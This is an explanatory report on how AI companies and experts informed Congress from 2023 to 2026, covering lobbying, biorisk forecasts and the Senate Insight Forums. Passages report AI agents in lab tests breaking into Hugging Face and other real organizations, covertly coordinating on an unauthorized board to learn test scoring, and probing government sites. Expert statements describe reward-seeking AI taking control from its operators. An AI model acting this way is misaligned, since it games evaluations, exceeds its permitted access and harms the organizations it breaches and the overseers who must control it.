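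Two professors testified with Amodei. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for work on the technique behind modern AI. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) told senators that he and many other leading researchers had shortened their estimates of when machines would match human intelligence. He wanted international rules like those for nuclear technology. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, said that the way AI works makes it harder to understand and control than other powerful technologies. Both professors supported Amodei's general alarm, but as far as press accounts show, they were mainly worried about controlling future systems, which is a separate matter from whether chatbots would help people make a virus by 2026.

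### What had happened by 2026

The part of Amodei's forecast about knowledge has held up fairly well. By early 2026, frontier models were beating experts on written biology tests, including questions about designing and troubleshooting laboratory procedures. In May 2025, 22 months after Amodei testified, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons.

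*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested whether novices can use this knowledge in a laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work either with AI models or with the internet alone. The participants attempted a set of tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic code. The researchers fixed their analysis plan before they knew which group had done better, and they describe the study as the largest public trial of its kind.

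About 5 percent of the group with AI finished the core tasks, compared with nearly 7 percent of the group without it. Only a handful of people in either group finished, so that difference could easily be chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, but the plausible range ran from about 0.7, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to about 2.6.

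This counts against the strong version of the forecast, in which AI supplies everything an unskilled attacker lacks. It is weaker evidence about the later part of the period Amodei forecast, because the trial took place in the summer of 2025, when that period had just begun, and the best models have improved a great deal since. No comparable public trial of 2026 models seems to exist. Participants might also have got more from the models with more practice.

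In 2023 Amodei warned about less well-resourced attackers. The labs' own assessments in 2026 give more weight to well-resourced groups, which probably already have people who can run a laboratory. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which describes the models' abilities and risks, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". But it judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons.

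Like the original forecast, that judgment came from the company that sells the model. Safeguards can also fail, and some scientists had already got around Anthropic's by September 2026.

No mass attack with an AI-designed or AI-assisted pathogen is publicly known. That is only weak evidence against Amodei's prediction, because he predicted a capability and few people want to carry out such an attack. On the evidence so far, he was roughly right about what the models would know and probably too early in predicting what beginners could do with that knowledge.

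### Did the warnings serve the companies?

Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control of the rules or agency that should restrain it. At the May hearing, Marcus, sitting next to Altman, worried that rules might burden everyone so heavily that "only the big players can do it", while nothing else changed.

The charge against the executives is roughly that they frightened Congress with talk of catastrophe to get a licensing system, which would protect large labs because smaller rivals couldn't afford to comply. On this view, the warnings were a business strategy, and Congress should discount them.

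**The accusation that executives used the fear of catastrophe to ask for licensing fits a few frontier labs at most, not established technology companies in general.** Altman plainly did this, since he justified licensing by pointing to artificial general intelligence. Amodei asked for mandatory tests before release, which is close to licensing if the government decides who passes. But IBM, a far older and larger company than OpenAI, opposed a new agency at the same hearing as Altman. Its view may also have suited its interests, since it sold AI to other businesses and wasn't competing to build the most powerful models.

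**Licensing would favor the large labs.** Marietje Schaake, a Stanford fellow and former member of the European Parliament, told the Times that Altman's proposals could benefit established companies like his. "He's not only an expert, he's a stakeholder," she said. If testing a model to the agency's satisfaction cost $30 million, a lab that spends a billion dollars on training would hardly notice, but a startup with $50 million in the bank would have to give up.

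Altman replied that small firms would be exempt. He told Welch that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and Pirate Wires (2023) described his plan the same way. An exemption protects a university group or a small startup but does little for a company that is about to catch up with the leaders. Elon Musk had not yet announced xAI when Altman testified, but within two years it passed the computing threshold in President Biden's order. Under a licensing law, xAI would have needed the agency's permission just as it became a serious competitor.

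Developers who publish their models for anyone to download would also be unable to recall copies if the agency withdrew the license. So this premise looks mostly right, but it doesn't show that licensing is a bad idea. Licenses also keep amateurs out of drug manufacturing and nuclear power, and few people object.

It is harder to establish that the companies wanted licensing to protect their market. Altman wrote in 2015 that governments should regulate the most powerful AI tools. He co-founded OpenAI that year, and it had no market to protect then. Marcus, who was no ally of Altman's, sat next to him at the hearing and told senators that his sincerity was obvious. That impression is weak evidence, and a sincere person can still benefit from what he recommends.

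The companies' later requests are a better test of whether they wanted licensing as a barrier to competitors. A lab with that motive should have kept asking for a license, but OpenAI didn't. In May 2025 Altman testified to senators again and warned them against ill-considered rules that would slow American AI down (Fortune, 2025). When Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in June 2026, which set up voluntary testing, Altman wrote that it "gets the balance right", according to the Miami Herald. That month Semafor reported that OpenAI was pushing key states to pass matching laws, which would amount to a national standard. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in September 2026, according to Reuters, but only after its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

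This record fits a long-term plan to keep competitors out of the market less well than it fits a milder criticism, that Altman risked little by asking for strict regulation in 2023. Congress was unlikely to pass it soon, and asking for it made him the adviser legislators trusted. Blumenthal said at the end of the May hearing that industries often support rules in general but oppose every actual rule, though he sensed that this time the willingness was genuine. It's also possible that Altman changed his mind, or adjusted to a president who disliked regulation. His public statements don't show which explanation is right.

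Anthropic has been more consistent. It was still proposing mandatory testing in June 2026, which is some evidence that Amodei meant what he said in 2023. But by then Anthropic was one of the largest labs, so it had more to gain from strict rules than when he first testified.

Even if the warnings served the companies' interests, that wouldn't be reason enough for Congress to discount them, because a claim can be both useful to the speaker and correct. Bengio and Russell, who had no frontier lab to protect, were also worried. Marcus, who told senators not to trust the companies, wanted a more intrusive regulator than Altman did. Legislators have better reason to be suspicious when only the company can check a claim, as with the study behind Amodei's forecast. The labs' later findings suggest that discounting the forecast completely would have been a mistake, but an independent trial in 2023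 would have given the subcommittee much more information than his assurance could.

Even if every witness had been sincere, there would still have been a risk of regulatory capture. Kennedy asked who was qualified to run the proposed agency, and Altman offered to send him names. In 2023, most of the people who knew how to test a frontier model worked at the labs, had recently left them or hoped to work there.

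## How do AI companies brief and lobby Congress now?

Sam Altman did much of OpenAI's work in Congress himself in 2023. The labs now have teams and budgets for it. Anthropic first registered to lobby in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 between July and September of that year, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). It spent $2.11 million in the same three months of 2026.

Their requests have changed too. Altman asked senators for a licensing agency in 2023 and for help with infrastructure in 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI emailed congressional offices to ask for safety legislation. By then, AI agents run by OpenAI and by Anthropic had broken into real organizations' computers.

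### How the labs reach an office

A lobbyist usually starts with the aide who handles a bill, and may ask for a different definition or a later deadline. If the aide wants to know what a model can do, the company can send a researcher to demonstrate one on a task the company picks. An aide who watches a model find a flaw in old software sees that it can succeed, but doesn't learn how often it fails or what it does without being asked.

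Members also meet executives in smaller groups. In 2026 a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable called "Artificial Intelligence and American Power" with AI executives and academics, according to an article that Rep. Min's office posted. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, raised the administration's use of AI in the war with Iran and AI's energy use. In classified briefings, a company can also describe a software flaw that nobody has fixed yet. But these briefings leave almost no public record, and aides without a security clearance can't attend. Some policymakers also travel to San Francisco to hear from the companies there.

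AI labs can also draft legislation. This fall, someone gave the press a draft federal AI safety law that Anthropic had written. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said policymakers had asked what the company's policy proposals would look like as legislation, and that it had shared the text with "a small number of congressional offices" already working on the subject. This resembles what Hall and Deardorff called a legislative subsidy, in which a lobbyist does drafting for an allied legislator for free.

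Cimino said Anthropic's draft would let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a model that had dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards, using an independent evaluator's assessment to support the request. Altman's 2023 licensing plan would have required a lab to get permission first, rather than requiring the government to go to court to stop it.

The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Cimino wrote that since 2024 Anthropic had supported this only in exchange for a very strong federal standard, and that the text left child protection, whistleblower laws and common-law liability to the states. He promised to revise it, but noted that some members of Congress won't pass a bill that doesn't constrain regulation at some level. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reprinted Cimino's explanation in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and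 Troubling*, replied that the draft was nowhere near a very strong standard. He argued that a company that circulates a bill is asking for what the bill contains, whatever else it would like. That seems right for congressional offices, since an aide short of time is more likely to copy the text than to look up the company's ideal policy.

### What the filings show

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires companies that employ lobbyists to report every quarter roughly how much they spent on lobbying, which issues and bills they worked on, and which chambers or agencies they contacted. They don't have to name the members or aides they met, or say which side they took. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes that the filings don't show whether a company supported each provision of a bill it listed, or prove that heavy spending achieved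 anything.

The law also defines lobbying narrowly. An employee normally counts as a lobbyist only if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of her work for the company over three months. Testimony to a committee and written answers to a legislator's request for specific information don't count as lobbying. A chief executive can therefore testify and spend a day in meetings at the Capitol without being listed as a lobbyist. When Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to engage with governments on AI policy, the group said it did not plan to lobby.

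These are the totals that news organizations have reported from the filings. A dash marks a period for which the coverage gave no total.

| Company | 2025 | January–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26 million | – | – |
| Google | $16.5 million | – | – |
| Nvidia | $6 million | – | $2.15 million |
| Anthropic | $6 million with OpenAI | $3.53 million | $2.11 million |
| OpenAI | $6 million with Anthropic | $2.22 million | $1.53 million |

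The 2025 totals for Meta, Google and the two labs come from Transformer. The half-year figures come from the Financial Times, as relayed by PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), and the remaining figures come from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The $7.5 million in Infobae's headline is a watchdog group's total for one quarter, but the three filings add up to $5.79 million.

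The figures aren't strictly comparable, because Nvidia used a definition from the tax code, which can include state lobbying and appeals to the public, while OpenAI and Anthropic used the one in the lobbying law. The Financial Times's reports on OpenAI's spending also conflict. In July 2025 the newspaper put spending for the first half of that year at $1.8 million, according to PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025). A year later it reported that $2.22 million was nearly double the earlier figure, which would make the earlier one a little over $1.1 million.

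OpenAI and Anthropic, the two labs most associated with warnings of catastrophe, are still among the smaller spenders on lobbying. Meta alone spent more than four times as much in 2025 as the two combined. Apple spent $3.1 million last quarter, and Microsoft has spent at least $2 million in every quarter since 2021, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026). These totals exclude spending by political committees that AI investors fund.

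Catastrophic risk is only one of the subjects these lobbyists cover. Anthropic's latest filing lists export controls, AI provisions in a children's safety bill, an executive order renaming AI "superintelligence", and a bill to make data center developers pay for their own electricity. OpenAI's filing lists copyright, cybersecurity assessments of frontier models, safety oversight, and antitrust protection for companies that share information. An aide can't tell from the filing whether OpenAI wanted more safety oversight or less.

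Anthropic has proposed mandatory testing and its lobbyists have drafted a bill, so Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, overstated the case when he told Infobae that all the money is on the side of no regulation. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute was more careful, telling the Financial Times that the lobbying has been "as much about deterring regulation" as about winning government support for the industry.

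Some of the most important lobbying may happen outside Congress. In October, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal wrote to the administration about the origins of Executive Order 14409, which set up voluntary testing of frontier models. According to Li Dan of the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, the senators cited press reports that a May draft had required a 60-day government evaluation and let the government block a dangerous model. After executives from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI objected, the administration made the scheme voluntary and narrower. Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk then reportedly complained to Trump, and the testing window shrank from 90 days to 30.

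The senators asked for records of the meetings and for the companies' answers to a 31-item questionnaire. If the reports are right, Anthropic's executives objected to a mandatory review in May and the company proposed mandatory testing in June. The executives may have accepted the principle but disliked details of the draft, such as the length of the review, and the records would help settle this.

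### From licenses to infrastructure

OpenAI CEO Sam Altman told senators in May 2023 that government regulation "will be critical" to reducing the risks of more powerful models. Two weeks later he signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Atlantic's *AI Doomerism Is a Decoy* (2023) called his testimony a toned-down version of that statement. When he returned to the Senate on May 8, 2025, he said that "investment in infrastructure is critical", according to The Independent's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and other US tech leaders testify to Congress*.

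The Commerce Committee titled the hearing "Winning the AI Race". Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the committee, asked whether the country would embrace entrepreneurial freedom or adopt Europe's "command and control policies". Altman testified with executives from Microsoft, the chipmaker AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave, and all four urged Congress to streamline the rules for AI projects. Senators of both parties asked about cybersecurity, privacy and misleading content.

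In 2023 Altman used artificial general intelligence to justify licensing. In his written testimony in 2025, he called it "weakly defined" and also "the most powerful tool ever created", as The New Republic's *AI Execs Are Demanding Government Support—No Questions Asked* reported. That year he presented it as a reason to build quickly, so that democracies would develop it before China.

Part of the difference comes from the committee, because a chair who wants to win the AI race invites witnesses to talk about it. But Altman wrote his own opening statement, and it matched what OpenAI was already asking for. In March 2025 the company had offered to collaborate with the government in return for regulatory relief, according to Exame. AI companies also tried and failed to get Congress to bar states from regulating AI, according to Fakti's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US* (2026).

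In spring 2026, Anthropic mainly warned about the hacking ability of Claude Mythos, which it had limited to about 50 partners. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported that the White House then opposed a plan to extend access to 120, partly on security grounds. What Anthropic's staff told lawmakers privately about the model is not public. Some members of Congress evidently took the danger seriously, because a bipartisan group pressed the White House to act on models that find flaws faster than anyone can fix them, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* newsletter.

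OpenAI was more wary of alarm that spring. In April Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, complained that some of the public conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences. A man had allegedly thrown a Molotov cocktail at Altman's gate the week before, Fortune (2026) reported.

By July, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on at least one danger: models that anyone can download and modify. Both would benefit from strict rules on such models, since they mostly sell access to closed ones. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described their shared position on July 22, two days after OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably behind the attack on Hugging Face. The labs have a reasonable argument, because OpenAI could move to contain its agents and nobody can recall a downloaded model, but the break-ins that Congress would soon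 ask about had come from closed labs.

### When did Congress hear about the break-ins?

The agents in OpenAI's test attacked Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. METR concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored.

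Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, the company worked out four days later, on July 20, that its agents had probably done it.

Anthropic made its own disclosure on July 30. Anadolu Agency reported that three of its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured tests going back to April, and that malicious code from one of the models had run on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September, according to Reuters. Later that month, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed US government sites over the summer.

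Neither company seems to have published when it first told Congress about any of this. Altman was at the Capitol for a meeting on July 29, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), but no account of what he said there about Hugging Face has come out.

Members' letters are better evidence of what they knew. In August Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, and 18 colleagues asked Speaker Mike Johnson to call the chief executives to testify at open hearings. They cited the companies' public announcements, according to Orlando Advocate's *Progressive Caucus Chair Leads Demand for AI CEOs to Testify*. In separate letters to Altman and Amodei, Casar and other Democrats asked how the incidents had happened and whether the companies had been negligent. These members had apparently learned of the break-ins from the news. The companies may still have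 told party leaders or the intelligence committees earlier.

METR published the number of agents and messages on August 26, more than five weeks after OpenAI traced the attack. Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who had questioned Altman in 2023, then opened an investigation and sent him 16 questions to answer by October 1. Hawley called the test "reckless" and objected to OpenAI's reported failure to take protective measures once it discovered the incident (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*).

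Anthropic faced a similar complaint from critics who said it was late to inform the authorities about a case involving government websites. The company denied any deliberate delay and said it had told the White House and the relevant agencies as soon as it finished its internal checks, according to Dir.bg's *Washington to the Leaders of the AI Industry*, a Bulgarian account of Axios's reporting. The company's answer doesn't mention Congress.

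The companies have a fair point that reporting an incident before a lab understands it may give legislators wrong facts. OpenAI could not have disclosed on July 16 something it hadn't yet discovered. But if a lab reports only after finishing its own checks, it decides when those checks are finished, and so when legislators learn of the incident.

A bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would require frontier developers to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security. If the 30 days ran from discovery, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face incident by August 19. The bill would also require developers to give a new safety board access to their models at least 45 days before release. Warner asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent on September 29, and Cruz objected. Roll Call's *Congress continues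 back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reported that Cruz thought the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and that he also wanted a federal law to deal with the patchwork of state rules.

That same day Amodei, Zuckerberg and other executives had lunch with Trump and Johnson at the White House, and the companies signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls. Johnson afterward praised the industry's "statement of principles" and did not commit to any legislation.

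### OpenAI's email of September 9

On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the frontier labs of "gambling with our lives". The company's head of alignment science, who works on making models follow human intentions, stayed in his job but agreed that AI could kill humanity. He put the odds at more than 10 percent in the next decade, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column of September 10.

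OpenAI approached Congress the next day. LaCasse cites Punchbowl News, which had seen an email to a number of congressional offices urging members to "act now to pass foundational AI safety legislation". In a post published the same day, Lehane laid out four goals:

- mandatory national safety requirements from Congress
- state laws that strengthen the wider system for AI safety
- standards that the frontier labs would develop together
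- global standards, "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities"

Five months earlier Lehane had been asking people to tone down the warnings.

The email was vague, and a company can support "foundational" legislation while opposing every bill that would bind it. OpenAI's position on an actual negotiation is more informative. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, found that OpenAI was the company most supportive of talks among senators on the Commerce Committee. Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups were skeptical because they thought the talks might let the industry police itself. OpenAI had moved a long way since 2025, but apparently toward the weaker of the available approaches. According to Dir.bg, officials later complained that its proposals were too vague and might hold back state laws.

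It's also doubtful that the email moved senators. Sources told Semafor that the resignation of Coxon, a researcher, had largely motivated the bill that Cruz, Majority Leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating. His resignation seems to have had more effect that week than a company with a lobbying budget of more than a million dollars a quarter. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quoted a House Democrat who wanted to "act with urgency", and Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private briefing with independent experts.

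Some other Republican leaders were not persuaded. Trump dismissed the effort to limit AI as a "conspiracy", and Johnson largely deferred to him, according to AP's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*.

### "Panic-inducing"

By October, lawmakers and aides in both parties saw the AI industry's leaders as a political liability, Curi (2026) reported in *Washington's message to AI execs*. Even officials who favored AI wished its founders would "shut up and just build their products … safely", according to passages from the article reprinted in Political Wire's *AI Leaders Become a Political Liability* (2026). Curi argued that talk of digital sentience and global catastrophe was turning a complicated debate about rules into "an impossible moral panic".

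The specific complaint was that executives swing between prosperity and ruin, sometimes at the same event. NDTV's Hindi account of the article names three critics:

- John Curtis, a Utah Republican, thought it would be hard to find an industry more cut off from ordinary Americans.
- Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, had written to Amodei on October 5 to object to his "panic-inducing" comments.
- Ro Khanna, who had left Altman's 2023 dinner reassured about hype, now said that people couldn't trust billionaires to make the decisions that keep them safe.

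Khanna and Moreno want nearly opposite things. In his letter, also covered in Stan (2026), *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*, Moreno pointed out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while warning that its technology might lead to human extinction. He wanted Amodei to talk more about how AI could improve lives and strengthen national security. Khanna objected to leaving safety decisions with the companies at all, and a more optimistic message from Altman wouldn't address that.

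AI companies can consistently promise great benefits and warn of disaster, since a model that helps chemists design medicines might also help someone design poisons. Moreno's point about the share sale is harder to answer. Anyone who thinks a product might kill everyone needs a good reason to keep building it, and the labs' usual reason is that less careful rivals would build it anyway. Congress can't easily check that claim. According to Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026), Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, called the warnings partly fundraising and partly ego. Paul Keary, who runs a consulting firm for executives, said some of his peers see them as genuine concern.

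Anthropic's reported answers addressed its conduct more than its tone. It denied delaying its notice to the government and said it was working with Trump's new Super Intelligence Force on a way to report incidents. It repeated that it would not support overriding state laws without strong enough national standards. Dir.bg reported no reply from OpenAI.

Offices also resent the timing of the companies' news. NDTV reported that OpenAI and Anthropic routinely release disclosures on Friday nights and blog posts over the weekend. Regulators wondered whether this was a strategy ahead of the companies' share sales or the work of inexperienced teams. OpenAI's disclosure about government sites fits the Friday pattern, since it came out by Friday, September 25, but Anthropic's July 30 disclosure came out on a Thursday.

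Congress would lose some of its earliest information if the executives took the advice to keep quiet. Axios's September column noted that the labs work with unreleased models weeks before the public sees them, so they often warn about progress the government can't observe. Congressional aides have good reason to discount a chief executive's forecast, but without a reporting law they have few other ways to learn what a new model did in testing.

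Amodei did not take the advice. On December 1, Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei had again asked the federal government to adopt his proposed rules for every frontier lab, and that the rules had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

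## What happens in closed-door meetings with experts?

The executives who testified in 2023 also met senators in private that year, often with their critics in the room. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, convened these meetings with Republicans Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana and Democrat Martin Heinrich of New Mexico. The four called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group. That summer they held three educational briefings for senators, the last of which was the first classified all-senators briefing devoted only to AI. They then held nine AI Insight Forums between September and December.

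Schumer had argued that ordinary committee hearings weren't enough for a technology moving this fast. AI also involves subjects handled by different committees, so none could have covered it alone.

At a forum, about 20 experts talked to one another while the four hosts moderated, whereas at a hearing senators take turns questioning a few witnesses in public. Other senators and their aides could attend the forums, but the press and the public could not. The first forum was scheduled to last six hours, and some later ones lasted two. Participants in the eighth submitted written statements of up to five pages beforehand.

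| Date in 2023 | Subject | Participants listed |
|---|---|---|
| September 13 | Opening forum | 31 |
| October 24 | Innovation | 21 |
| November 1 | Workforce | 15 |
| November 1 | High-impact uses, such as lending and health care | 16 |
| November 8 | Elections and democracy | 18 |
| November 8 | Privacy and liability | 16 |
| November 29 | Transparency and copyright | 19 |
| December 6 | Long-term and "doomsday" risks | 17 |
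| December 6 | National security | 21 |

These numbers come from the lists the working group published in 2024. They add up to 174, but a few people attended twice. Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*, counted only 22 people at the first forum. The official list for that day includes several pairs of people from the same organization, such as Mark Zuckerberg and Nick Clegg of Meta, which may explain some of the gap.

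Miller counted 108 attendees across the first six forums, including 44 from industry, nearly 40 from civil society (which includes think tanks and labor unions) and 14 from universities. The mix varied a good deal between forums. About 60 percent of the people at the first forum were well-known figures from big technology companies, including Sam Altman and Elon Musk. The workforce forum had five union leaders among its 15 participants. The national security forum had one union leader and two civil liberties groups, alongside many defense and technology companies.

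More than 65 senators came to the first forum, though the organizers didn't let them ask questions. Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, had expected "a nothingburger" but said she learned a lot. Attendance had fallen by December, when Tammy Baldwin and Alex Padilla, both Democrats, were the only senators besides the four hosts to attend any part of the forum on doomsday scenarios. More aides and guests than usual came, so staff may have learned more from it than senators did.

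### The doomsday forum

In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, Schumer (2023) promised to discuss the risks "in concrete and sober terms", with an hour on the dangers and an hour on solutions. He also asked everyone to stop comparing AI to fire, electricity, nuclear power or bioweapons. Several participants had already made such comparisons in their written statements.

He then gave the 17 participants up to 30 seconds each to state their "p(doom)" and "p(hope)" for artificial general intelligence (AGI). P(doom) is researchers' slang for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe, put his p(doom) in the double digits. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who had testified in July, rejected the question. He told Miller that doom is a decision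 problem, not something to forecast like the weather, because people are still choosing what to build.

The written statements give the arguments more fully. In the starkest, *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, Bourgon (2023) argued that if smarter-than-human AI comes before anyone solves alignment (getting AI systems to want what people want), the most likely outcome is human extinction. He wrote that AI has tended to pass human ability soon after researchers automate a task such as chess, and he expected the same for persuasion and for strategizing about how to gain power. He also argued that developers can't reliably choose what a system wants, because they "grow" modern systems by training them instead of designing them part by part. A system wouldn't need to hate people to harm them, since humans have wiped out other species just because our goals conflicted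 with theirs. He didn't think the systems of 2023 posed a threat of extinction.

Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, focused on how a machine could get the wrong goal. King Midas made this kind of mistake when he asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and got it. Russell thinks social media algorithms are an early case, because companies told them to maximize clicks and the algorithms learned to manipulate people. Language models worry him more, since they learn by imitating humans and nobody knows what objectives they pick up. He also said an AI system doesn't need a robot body to be dangerous, because AI systems can already send email, buy DNA synthesis online and hire people.

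The third of the worried scientists was Yoshua Bengio, who had also testified in July. Bengio (2023), in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, described three ways an AI system could end up with harmful goals:

- Someone could deliberately tell it to preserve itself above all else.
- Developers could try to give it safe goals and fail, since they don't know how to do this reliably.
- A system that developers train with rewards could come to value the reward itself, and take control from its operators to keep the rewards coming.

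People could also lose control gradually, by handing over one decision after another to keep up with competitors who do the same. Bengio was more careful than Bourgon about the odds. He called catastrophe a distinct possibility and conceded that there is a limit to how confident anyone can be about dangers that researchers haven't reproduced in a lab.

They asked for different things. Russell wanted developers to prove that a system is safe before they release it, and Bengio wanted proof before they finish training it. Bourgon wanted an international agreement not to build smarter-than-human AI until there was a scientific consensus that it was safe. The timing matters because a check at release comes too late if a model can escape or deceive its developers during training or testing. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

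Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, thought the discussion itself was dangerous. He complained that people predict the end of humanity with little or no data, and that the resulting panic could produce rules that stifle useful technology (Casado, 2023, *Written Statement of Martin Casado*). Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who runs an investment fund, also called the fears vastly overhyped. He described AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internet (Ng, *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*).

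Casado had a point about data in 2023, when the case for loss of control rested mostly on theory and small experiments, but a shortage of data doesn't show that the risk is low. Russell told Miller that people are entitled to be skeptical if they already know how to control such systems, and that nobody in the room claimed to know how.

One skeptic was Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology think tank. In *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, Omaar (2023) compared the fear of "God-like AI" to the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would create a black hole and swallow the Earth. Some physicists had taken that possibility seriously, but no such black hole appeared when the collider ran. She still proposed an institute, modeled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, that would define AGI, test for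 it and plan what to do if someone built it.

Her comparison leaves out that physicists were reassured because cosmic rays had been hitting the Earth at higher energies than the collider's for billions of years without catastrophe. There is no such record for machines smarter than people. Her institute is a sensible idea on almost any view of the risk, but if Bourgon is right, it would be too late by the time the institute found out that somebody had built AGI.

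Russell said that several participants put their p(doom) at zero, and that they were almost exactly the people with money at stake. That description fits Casado and Ng. But the forum also included Jared Kaplan of Anthropic and Aleksander Mądry of OpenAI, whose companies profit from AI and whose chief executives had told senators it could be catastrophic. Miller's account doesn't include their answers. Interests can also push estimates up, since MIRI exists to study this danger. Attendees said the group quickly dismissed the theory that labs were raising alarm to get rules that would shut out competitors.

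A third group objected to the emphasis on the future. Janet Haven, who leads the research institute Data & Society (2023), told senators that the best way to deal with AI's theoretical risks was to deal with the harm it was already doing. She wanted enforceable rules on civil rights, transparency and data protection, and a right not to use AI. Okezue Bell, president of the group Fidutam, said discrimination and disinformation might "snowball" into large-scale risks. He thought one of the most contentious questions was whether AGI should be the main doomsday scenario.

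Rules that make companies explain and test their systems would probably help with both kinds of harm. But a law against biased hiring software wouldn't stop a model from copying itself to another server, so Haven's approach covers only part of what worried Bengio.

Afterward Schumer told reporters that the panelists had taken a calmer approach than many experts, according to the Washington Examiner's *'Doomsday' artificial intelligence*, although one of them had just told the Senate in writing to expect extinction. In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, Schumer (2023) listed points he thought everyone could agree on, including that competition among open-source developers could, under certain conditions, make AI safer. That is hard to reconcile with the statements from Russell, who thought open models dramatically increased every risk he listed from current AI systems, and Bengio, who warned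 that publishing the most capable models could lead to catastrophe.

### What reached the roadmap

In May 2024 the working group published its conclusions as a 31-page policy roadmap for the Senate's committees. The December forum had been called "Risk, Alignment, and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios", but the roadmap's section on the subject was titled "Safeguarding Against AI Risks". The senators mentioned "potential doomsday scenarios" in their introduction, but the terms "extinction" and "loss of control" don't appear in the document.

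| Question | Proposals to the forum | Senate roadmap |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to show that a model is safe? | The developer, to a regulator (Russell, Bengio) | Companies are encouraged to test, and not to release systems that fall short of industry standards |
| When should tests be compulsory? | Before release, or before full training | Committees should work out what circumstances would justify a requirement |
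| What about AGI? | An international coalition whose members agree not to build smarter-than-human AI yet (Bourgon) | Committees should define AGI, estimate how likely and how dangerous it is, then develop a policy |
| Should the government control chips? | A registry, and a limited number of monitored computing clusters (Bourgon) | Committees should look into security mechanisms built into chips |

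The senators did adopt weaker versions of some of the worried scientists' ideas. They favored rules based on what a model can do, and suggested proxy measures where tests are inadequate, much as Bengio had suggested using computing power. They also asked committees to consider when a model would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it, and referred them to two existing commissions' recommendations on bioweapons.

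The roadmap was far more definite about money than about severe risk. The senators wanted at least $32 billion a year for AI innovation outside defense, as soon as possible. On severe risk, they mostly used the verbs "consider", "explore" and "encourage".

The senators were looking for areas of consensus but found none on catastrophic risk. They reported that participants "varied substantially in their level of concern" and mostly agreed on the need for more research. That summary seems fair, but it leaves out the reasons. A senator who read only the roadmap would learn that some experts were quite concerned, but not that the disagreement was about whether anyone can control an AI system's goals. The appendix links to written statements from 16 of the 17 participants, so an aide could find the reasons there.

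### The House task force

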